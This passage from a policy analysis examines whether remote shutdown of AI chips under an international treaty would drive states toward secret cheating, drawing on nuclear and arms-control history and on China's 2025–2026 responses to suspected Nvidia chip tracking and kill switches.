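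This is the closest historical analogue to chips under a rival's control. Some evidence suggests that the occupation encouraged secrecy. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, wrote to the former crown prince in September 1925 that Germany first needed to free its soil from occupation, and until then would have to manoeuvre and avoid great decisions. A government with that aim had to appear compliant. Coercion also led to secret rearmament more directly. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in 1923 over missed reparations, the German army responded by secretly ordering fighter aircraft from the Dutch firm Fokker. About 50 of them later equipped Lipetsk.

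The comparison with German rearmament is seriously flawed, though, because Germany had no lawful way to leave the treaty. The occupation therefore cannot have turned an open exit into a secret one. Germany could comply, cheat, or openly defy the Allies with an army too small to fight them. Objectors to remote shutdown need a case in which a state had a usable exit clause but was deterred from using it by fear of losing something the other side controlled.

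The occupation also kept German forces away from the French border, pressed Germany to pay reparations and reassured a French public that had wanted a permanent frontier on the Rhine. It therefore threatened Germany over much more than arms violations, and the Allies ended it partly because they had reached a new settlement on reparations.

The timing also weakens the analogy. If fear for the Rhineland had been the main reason for secrecy, Germany should have become more open after June 1930, when the Allied occupation ended. Instead it concealed its rearmament for almost five more years, until Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. Germany's more persistent fear was that France or Poland would attack while it was still weak. The occupation may have given Germany more reason to hide its rearmament, but the secrecy did not depend on it.

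The German case may understate the effect of remote shutdown. The Allies spent money and lost goodwill by keeping troops in the Rhineland, and Britain in particular wanted to bring them home. Withholding an operating licence is far cheaper, so a state with controlled chips might take the threat more seriously than Germany took the risk of a longer occupation.

### North Korea: concealment first, notice afterwards

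North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested it had done so several times, and satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The agency demanded access to the sites in February 1993, and North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March.

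By then North Korea was close to being caught, so its notice added little to what the other parties had learned from the samples, but it did serve as a bargaining move. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994, after the United States had considered bombing its reactor, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

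The oil shipments gave the other side something to withhold. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. The next month the consortium supplying the oil decided to stop deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, because all but one day of its 1993 notice period had already run. According to Finke, it cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the agency.

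The NPT has no procedure for pausing a withdrawal notice and resuming it ten years later, as North Korea did, and on the stricter reading North Korea had to give the other parties another three months' notice. Finke notes that no other state has used the NPT's exit clause.

Stopping the oil is the closest parallel in these cases to refusing to renew a licence. Once the oil stopped, North Korea had less to gain by appearing to comply, so it restarted its reactor and left the treaty openly instead of becoming more secretive about plutonium. It kept its uranium programme hidden, and did not show a centrifuge plant to visiting American scientists until 2010. A threat to withhold something encourages concealment only while the state still hopes to keep receiving it. If licences lapsed as soon as other states suspected a purge, a state might respond with open defiance, provided it had already secured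 enough uncontrolled chips.

North Korea gave one day's formal notice of its treaty withdrawal in 2003, but it did not test its first nuclear weapon until October 2006, nearly four years after that announcement and about 14 years after inspectors first had doubts. Other governments had ample time to respond but could not agree on how.

### Reading a small and biased sample

These cases seem at first to support the objection. The two states that left openly faced no hostage and no serious punishment, while the two weaker states, which had more to fear, hid what they were doing. But Russia cheated in secret even though it was powerful and had no hostage to lose.

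Ease of concealment explains the pattern about as well. Nobody can build a battleship or a field of missile silos without large shipyards or earthworks, so Japan and the United States would have gained little from pretending to comply. Other violations were easier to hide. Russia's missile looked much like legal ones, Germany's schools were in another country, and a coin-sized plutonium sample can establish what a reactor's owner has done but not where the rest of the material is. On this reading, the most important question for an AI agreement is whether a purge or bypass would leave visible traces. A purge large enough to allow the training of a leading model would be hard to hide, like a field of silos, while a search for a software flaw would be easier to hide, like Russia's missile.

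Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the result depends on which cases are chosen. Including Iraq and Iran, which both hid nuclear work while members of the NPT, would have shifted the sample further towards secret cheating.

A deeper problem is that historians can find every open exit, because each leaves a dated letter in an archive, but they know only of the secret violations that someone discovered or confessed to. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for almost 20 years after signing the 1972 convention that banned it. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989, and Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission. No party has ever used the convention's exit clause, which requires three months' notice.

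Proper notice can also conceal earlier secret preparation. Without evidence of the naval staff's decision in August 1934, Japan would appear to have begun planning only after it announced its intentions. Other governments may have prepared much more than drawings before they gave notice, and a historian with only the diplomatic correspondence would conclude that they had withdrawn honestly.

Deterrence is just as hard to see in the historical record. A government that considered cheating, decided it had too much to lose and stayed in the treaty would leave at most a few classified memos. Even if the threat of losing something valuable often deterred cheating, these cases would not show it.

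## Comparative studies: whether exposure to attack or sanctions drives programmes into secrecy

Political scientists who compare many nuclear programmes can look for deterrence that case histories miss, because they include states that gave up early or never began. A nuclear programme that other states can bomb, or cut off from money and equipment, resembles a stock of AI chips that they can disable. No study appears to have counted governments that would have left a treaty openly but cheated because of the threat of attack or sanctions. Existing studies examine how threatened states pursue a bomb, which states start a programme, and when their rivals attack.

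### How states pursue a bomb that others want to stop

Most research on the spread of nuclear weapons focuses on why states want them, but Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) examines how states pursue them. He classified every known pursuer by its strategy and studied only India in detail. His book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) develops the theory and argues that fear of preventive action drives many of these governments' calculations. According to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, the book counts at least 29 countries that made some nuclear effort, of which 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded.

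The theory predicts a state's strategy from a sequence of questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book.

1. Does the state face an acute threat to its security? If not, it develops the technology and leaves the question of a weapon open.
2. Has a great power formally guaranteed its security? If so, it holds the option in reserve in case the guarantee fails, as Japan does.
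3. Is there a consensus at home in favour of a bomb? Without one, the state waits on the threshold.
4. Could other states stop it by force or economic pressure? If they couldn't, it races for the bomb, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
5. Will a major power shield it for reasons of its own? The United States shielded Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A state with no such protector hides its programme.

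Six of the ten successful states were too strong for others to stop, and three had a protector. Only South Africa hid its programme all the way to a weapon. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried to hide theirs and were caught. Narang said in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that the pressure to hide helps other countries, because secrecy makes a programme inefficient and gives them time to find it. A secret purge of controlled chips would probably also be inefficient and give other countries time to find it.

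Leaders can survive getting caught, however. In 2007 Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor, which Narang says was then within weeks of completion, but President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another 17 years. Narang thinks such leaders often calculate that they are risking the programme and not the regime. A government that reasons this way will take chances that the penalty on paper would seem to rule out.

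Narang's model correctly classifies more than 85 percent of the historical cases, but he knew how those cases had turned out when he built it, and deciding whether others could have stopped a given country takes much judgement. Any programme that was never discovered is missing from the data. Shaw adds that the book leaves out states that never seriously considered a bomb, and so can't explain why most countries haven't pursued one.

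A state can also hide a programme without cheating on a treaty. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after dismantling its weapons, so its secrecy did not violate that treaty. Iraq, Libya and Syria hid their programmes while they were members, and none of them gave notice of withdrawal first. Their behaviour is closer to what critics of remote shutdown predict, although a state that hopes to escape attack while it builds a bomb would be unlikely to give notice under any exit clause.

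The United States and China were both able to race for nuclear weapons because nobody could stop them. If each could shut down the other's AI chips, both could be stopped, and in Narang's theory a state that can be stopped hides its programme unless it has a protector. Whether a state leaving the treaty had protection would depend on the licensing rules. An ally could shield it if one friendly government's signature were enough to renew a licence, but not if every member had to sign.

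### Sanctions that succeed before anyone sees them

Narang's hiders have already decided to build a bomb, but *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines the earlier decision to start a weapons programme. From 1976 the United States threatened to withdraw military and economic support from countries that sought nuclear weapons, and Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. Miller argues that most governments that relied on American support then chose not to start. Those that started anyway had little to lose or had already accepted the loss, so sanctions seldom worked against them. Sanctions therefore look ineffective if they are judged only by the cases in which Washington imposed them.

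According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, or roughly one every two years. Only a couple did so between then and 2014, or about one every 17 years. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller finds statistically that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons once the sanctions policy was in place, and that this deterrent effect accounts for most of the decline.

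He finds that sanctions generally don't stop a programme already under way, but that they can if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished. Taiwan, which was dependent in this way, gave up its suspect nuclear work under American pressure in the 1970s, then resumed it in secret. After the deputy director of its nuclear institute defected in 1988 and the work was exposed, Washington quickly made Taiwan stop again.

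Reviewers in a roundtable at the scholarly forum ISSF broadly agreed that Miller had made a strong contribution on sanctions. But it is difficult to separate the effect of sanctions from other changes in the same years, such as growing NPT membership and tighter export rules in supplier countries. Bell et al. (2023) credit American success to a wider set of tools, including leverage over civilian nuclear energy and cooperation with the Soviet Union. Many states that depended on the United States for trade and aid also had American military protection, so they had less need of a bomb.

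An increase in undetected programmes could also explain some of the apparent decline, but probably little of it, since a weapons programme employs thousands of people and most known secret ones came to light within a couple of decades. A search for a flaw in a chip's software might employ a few dozen, so a similar decline in known violations of an AI treaty would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

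If Miller is right, most countries that rely on licensed foreign chips would stay in a treaty rather than risk losing them. His exception suggests that the threat needs to be unmistakable from the start, because a government that misjudges the threat may begin a purge it would otherwise have avoided.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) bears on the separate question of whether a government is right to fear attack. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In their statistical tests, three factors made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target, and widely differing foreign policy interests.

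The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they believe a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

The result for past conflict is statistically strong, with an estimate of 2.845 and a standard error of about 1. Fox and colleagues reproduced it in 2020 from the original data and code, but did not test whether it holds under other reasonable methods. The events are also rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. States can attack only what they have found, so the data show which known programmes attract attack, but not how well secrecy protects the others.

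### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was an NPT member, and the reactor was subject to international inspection. Many people, especially in Israel, have cited the raid ever since as proof that a preventive strike can work.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources and interviews with people who had worked in the programme. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without an organised effort to build one. The raid set off a secret weapons programme. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, who then led work on enriching uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor, and the programme wasted much effort, but a decade later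 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) cites her article and weighs the unintended risks of coercion alongside its chances of success.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Former colleagues have questioned his reliability, so these figures are at best evidence that the programme grew.

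Others had already doubted that the raid achieved much. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and Richard Betts wrote in 2006 of an "Osirak fallacy". Hal Brands and David Palkki disagree with Braut-Hegghammer about Iraq's aims before the raid. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), they used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons for a confrontation with Israel. If they are right, the raid changed Iraq's methods more than its aims.

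Defenders of the raid also point out that France never rebuilt the reactor and that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, treat delay as the purpose of such attacks. By that standard, the raid could have succeeded even if it made Saddam more determined, because the new route to a bomb took longer.

The two sides disagree about Saddam's intentions and the length of the delay, but nobody disputes that Iraq's work after 1981 was secret or that Iraq stayed in the NPT throughout. It is less certain how much the strike contributed to the secrecy. As an NPT member, Iraq could not have openly enriched uranium for a bomb, so if it was going to seek one anyway, it would have concealed some of the work even without the raid. But Iraq did learn in 1981 that an inspected facility at a known address was an easy target. If a rival switched off a government's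 declared chips, that government would learn something similar about declaring them.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a more recent case, and its government has openly tied inspections to the threat of attack. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. They had accounted for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, near the 90 percent that weapons require. In June the agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States joined, and Iran shut the inspectors out.

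Some cooperation returned that autumn. Iran and the agency agreed new procedures in Cairo on 9 September. In November the IAEA (2025) reported access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025) states that there had been no inspections since June, but the agency is the better source on its own inspections. Meanwhile, European governments had brought back UN sanctions. On 20 November the agency's board demanded full information on the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

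A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heavy fighting eased in April. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power plant, in September. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

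Iran's stated reasons resemble the objection to remote shutdown. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that supervision could not restart while the United States was threatening to attack. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes him as ruling out access until Iran's conditions are met and the war is over for good.

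The agency cannot verify the location of the 440.9 kg, or of the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium that Iran also held, and it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of this material. The 440.9 kg could supply up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The lack of verification does not show that Iran has moved or used the material. Grossi said in July that the agency believed the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). On 28 October he told the Security Council that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

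The most suspicious known facility is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. The agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats suspect that it is in tunnels beneath the city. The evidence for another enrichment site, at Pickaxe Mountain, is even weaker. Newsmax relays a New York Times report that experts believe Iran may be operating one there, and Iran has not let inspectors in.

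JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes* reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the country built underground to protect its sites from attack, not to conceal them. He may be sincere, but a tunnel both protects and conceals, and a rival can't tell which purpose its builders had in mind. A state that quietly moved computing to uncontrolled chips as insurance against an unfair shutdown would have the same trouble proving its good faith.

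Iran has talked openly about leaving the NPT. Members of parliament tabled a withdrawal bill in late March 2026, and PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) covered another step in September. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The National Security Council would make the decision, and the leader would have the final say. A senior lawmaker told the Fars news agency that parliament would pass the necessary law as soon as the state decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. As of late November Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

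This behaviour only partly fits the objection. Exposure to attack has clearly made Iran less transparent. But Iran refuses inspections openly, while insisting that it still meets its obligations, and it publicly threatens to withdraw. The threat may be more useful for bargaining than withdrawal itself, which would require three months' notice and might invite another attack. Iran also built nuclear facilities in secret long before 2025, so the strikes can't have started its secrecy.

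Narang regards the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a rare instrument that moved a state from hiding a programme back to merely keeping the option open. Iran accepted limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions, until the United States left the deal in 2018. The deal added a reward for openness to an existing threat of punishment. A state whose chip licences lapse on the day it gives notice of withdrawal gets no such reward.

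### How leverage can deter and conceal at once

Miller's deterred states and Narang's hiders are different governments responding to similar pressure. States with the most to lose, or with only a moderate desire for a bomb, don't start a programme, while those that want a bomb badly enough to go ahead learn to hide their work. The same split appears in the earlier worked example, where the power to shut down chips keeps some states in the treaty and leads others to cheat.

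Suppose that under weak pressure eleven states start programmes, seven openly and four in secret. Strong pressure then deters nine of them. Of the remaining two, one would have hidden its programme anyway, and the other hides only because of the stronger pressure. The proportion of programmes that are secret has risen from 36 percent to 100 percent, while the number of secret programmes has halved from four to two. A critic who studies the two remaining programmes will correctly conclude that pressure leads states to hide them, and someone who counts programmes will correctly conclude that pressure deters them.

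Which of them matters more depends on what a state that switches from open withdrawal to covert cheating can do in secret. A hidden nuclear programme usually leaves years to respond, but a hidden AI project might leave only months.

### Where chips differ from reactors

Hiding a reactor helps protect it from air strikes because the attacker has to know where to aim, but hiding a controlled chip doesn't prevent shutdown, because the chip stops when its licence lapses, wherever it is. A state threatened with shutdown therefore can't just hide its equipment, as Iraq and Syria did. It needs uncontrolled chips or a working bypass, and if it can get neither, hiding won't keep its chips running. In this respect, the nuclear record probably overstates the risk that a threatened state will turn to covert cheating.

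Unlike bombing, a shutdown can also avoid killing anyone. Outside attack may harden a government and silence its critics at home, but a government that loses its computing for a month has less reason for revenge, as long as hospitals and other essential services keep running. Because a shutdown can do less harm, it is easier to order than the attacks that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied.

Sanctions take years to have their full effect, and the target can adapt in the meantime. A shutdown takes full effect when the current licences expire, or immediately if there is a working kill switch, so the target has to do almost all its adapting beforehand. This should strengthen deterrence among states that cannot prepare in secret, but make early secret preparation more attractive to states that can.

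A reversible shutdown gives a state less reason to turn to secrecy than an attack does. Once Israel had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, it could no longer restrain Iraq by threatening that reactor. Chips whose licences have lapsed are still intact, and their owner can use them again by returning to compliance, so the owner still has a reason to comply after being punished. A permanent kill switch removes that reason, which makes its effect closer to that of bombing.

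The most important difference may be what triggers the penalty. The American sanctions that Miller studied punished states for pursuing nuclear weapons, openly or in secret, and giving notice of leaving a treaty would not by itself have triggered them. If the parties to an AI agreement stopped renewing licences on the day a country gave notice, that country would almost certainly lose its chips, while a secret cheat would lose them only if caught. Miller's evidence that dependent states comply comes from a system that did not favour secret cheating over open withdrawal in this way.

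## Observed reactions to chips suspected of remote control

Reactors and sanctions are only analogies for AI chips, but China has already had to decide how to respond to chips it suspected a rival could turn off. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip the company sold there. The US had lifted its block on those sales only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

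The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chips and submit proof. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC cited calls by some American lawmakers for exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions. It also cited disclosures by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for this and for "remote shutdown" had matured.

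The claim about shutdown went further than the public evidence. O'Gara and colleagues discuss using location reports to find diverted chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls, but only as an option for future hardware. A government that read such proposals could still reasonably conclude that some Americans wanted a way to turn chips off remotely.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no "backdoors", or hidden means of remote access or control. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that nobody should build them in, because hackers would find them too. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. The company does defend monitoring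 software that customers choose to install and control themselves.

It is very hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden function. One Chinese commentator in Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* argued that someone could insert malicious code while making, packaging or testing a chip and that buyers would struggle to find it. Demanding proof therefore gave the CAC a reason to restrict the H20 whether or not Nvidia was telling the truth.

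According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Chinese law does not usually treat a summons like Nvidia's as a penalty, and the fines that might have followed were small. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal security review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company within two months, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

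Geopolitechs also translates a warning from China's Ministry of State Security, issued ten days before the summons, that manufacturers might use backdoors in foreign chips to turn on cameras and microphones or to collect data. Beijing was therefore worried about spying as well as shutdown, and its later decisions do not show how much each fear influenced them.

### American tracking rules and Nvidia's software

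The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Periodic audits at the customer's site would satisfy its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The strictest option would require chips to answer a signal that checks their location.

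The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department would also have to study further safeguards against misuse, according to a congressional press release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Beijing might see that study as a first step towards remote shutdown.

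Nvidia has meanwhile released its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented as a way for data-centre operators to monitor and optimise their chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a program on their servers that sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software can show where each chip is but cannot disable it, and that operators could decline to use it.

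Cloud companies now have less choice about enrolling in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that those in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable.

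The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

None of this contradicts Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switch. But the company had defended monitoring software partly by saying that customers could refuse it, and some no longer can. Its industry association had also called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", while Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The evidence for the CAC's suspicion about tracking is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its suspicion about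 shutdown.

### What China told its companies

A government that suspects imported chips contain a remote control can demand proof, openly refuse the chips, openly replace them, or secretly evade the control. China's known reactions have all been among the first three, though it published few of the instructions involved.

| Date | What the authorities did | Type | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
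| July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia over the H20 | Demand for proof | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Discouraged companies from using the H20 | Refusal | Unnamed sources |
| August 2025 | Told data centres to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers | Substitution | Press reports |
| Autumn 2025 | Ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips | Substitution | Unnamed sources |
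| January 2026 | Told customs agents not to admit the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip | Refusal | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Banned imports of some Nvidia chips | Refusal | Press reports |
| July 2026 | Agreed to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers of H200s | Limited acceptance | Press reports |

The notices of August 2025 are the best evidence that security fears affected purchasing. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the notices were strongest for work related to government or national security. If China had only wanted to help domestic chipmakers, it would have had less reason to single out those uses.

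Of the reactions recorded here, the order to state-funded data centres comes closest to a purge. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Replacing chips at that stage causes relatively little disruption, because few of them are doing useful work. The order also covered chips from AMD and Intel, so it fits a policy of favouring domestic suppliers at least as well as a specific fear of the H20.

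Chinese authorities gave no reason for barring the H200, according to The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. Analysts suggested that Beijing wanted leverage before a visit by President Trump. One of them, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, said in Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026) that Beijing was seeing what concessions it could win on American technology controls. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* describes an industrial motive instead. Officials were considering a rule requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set share of domestic chips. Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* likewise links the ban in May to China's wish to make its own chips.

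### Purchases that went ahead

Chinese companies were much less worried than their regulator. They knew of the accusations against the H20, but by the end of 2025 they had ordered more than two million H200s, a faster chip also made by Nvidia. At about $27,000 each, the orders came to at least $54 billion. By the estimates used earlier, the chips would have roughly doubled China's stock of AI computing power if Nvidia had delivered them all.

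Beijing then allowed companies to buy a fraction of that demand. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. In mid-July, an American official still described the number of chips that had arrived as very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

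ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 shipments to China in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By November Nvidia itself had stopped shipping them. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to the end of October, according to Eastland.

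The timing suggests that suspicion of remote control was not the main cause of China's restrictions. Nvidia made its tracking software generally available in May 2026, two months after the House committee approved the Chip Security Act. If suspicion had been the main cause, China should have tightened its rules that summer. It did ban some imports in May, but in July it loosened its rules for the H200 because its AI companies needed more computing power. China seems to have treated the risk as a reason to limit its dependence on American chips, but to have accepted some dependence when its need was great enough.

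Chinese companies have also accepted a more obvious form of foreign control by renting computing in overseas data centres. They can lose access whenever the host country or the United States changes its rules. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an IFP forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from such rentals by the end of 2027.

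On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The rules are closer to a real shutdown than anything that has happened to chips inside China. China's foreign ministry publicly called them "economic coercion" and promised to protect Chinese interests, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Shares in SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent as investors bet on substitution. A few weeks of reaction can't show whether anyone also began to prepare in secret.

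### Smuggling is a different kind of evasion

Secret evasion, the fourth type of reaction, is easy to find in the chip trade, but the known cases involve export controls. Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each (Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The Chinese government had never promised to keep American chips out, so even if it tolerated the smuggling, it was not secretly breaking an agreement.

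The smugglers' customers were trying to get the same chips that their government suspected of having a hidden off-switch. This suggests that many buyers either did not believe the off-switch existed or thought the chips were worth the risk. It does not show how a state would treat an off-switch it knew to be real.

A state purging suspect chips might still use the smugglers' routes, and public trade records would show little of that traffic. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified only $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moving along South-East Asian routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth reached Chinese buyers.

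A closer test would be a case in which a customer agreed to run Fleet Intelligence and then secretly falsified its reports. No such case appears to have come to light, but compulsory use of the software is very recent. Even such a case would involve a company deceiving its supplier, and a company has far fewer resources and far less at stake than a state.

### What this implies for a state leaving a treaty

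China's conduct gives some support to the third step of the objection, in which a state foresees a shutdown and changes its behaviour. A bill before a foreign legislature and a few technical proposals were enough for the CAC to act, although Nvidia denied that any off-switch existed. Suspicion probably also sped up the replacement of foreign chips in sensitive government work. How much suspicion affected the wider market is much harder to judge, because China already wanted to replace foreign chips and was bargaining with Washington over trade, so it might have issued the same orders if nobody had mentioned remote shutdown.

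The evidence is weaker on whether a state would replace its chips secretly. China complained about the H20 in public, and journalists learned of its unpublished instructions within days or weeks. But China had little reason to hide its reaction. No agreement required it to keep American chips, and a public complaint could put pressure on Nvidia, discourage Congress from mandating trackers and help domestic manufacturers. A treaty member replacing its chips would have much more reason for secrecy.

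The leaks suggest that a purge would be hard to conceal if it required instructions to many companies. Reuters heard about the customs order the same week officials gave it. However, other instructions may have stayed secret, and a government could fill one military data centre with uncontrolled chips without notifying anyone.

China had also received nothing in return for accepting the risk it saw in the H20. Under a reciprocal treaty, it would hold the same power over American chips, which might make the risk easier to tolerate. Because China could stop buying Nvidia's chips without notice or explanation, it never had to choose between leaving an agreement openly and preparing to leave in secret.

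## Treaty designs meant to keep open withdrawal cheaper than cheating

A treaty can try to ensure that a state loses less by giving notice than by cheating, though it cannot let members leave as freely as China stopped buying Nvidia's chips. In the earlier example, a state whose chips are worth 100 loses 90 by giving notice and 80 by cheating, assuming an 80 percent chance of shutdown after notice and a 40 percent chance that the other members detect a purge.

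The table shows both costs recalculated for several treaty designs. Designs labeled "published" have appeared in print, while those labeled "inferred" follow from the example and seem to have no published version.

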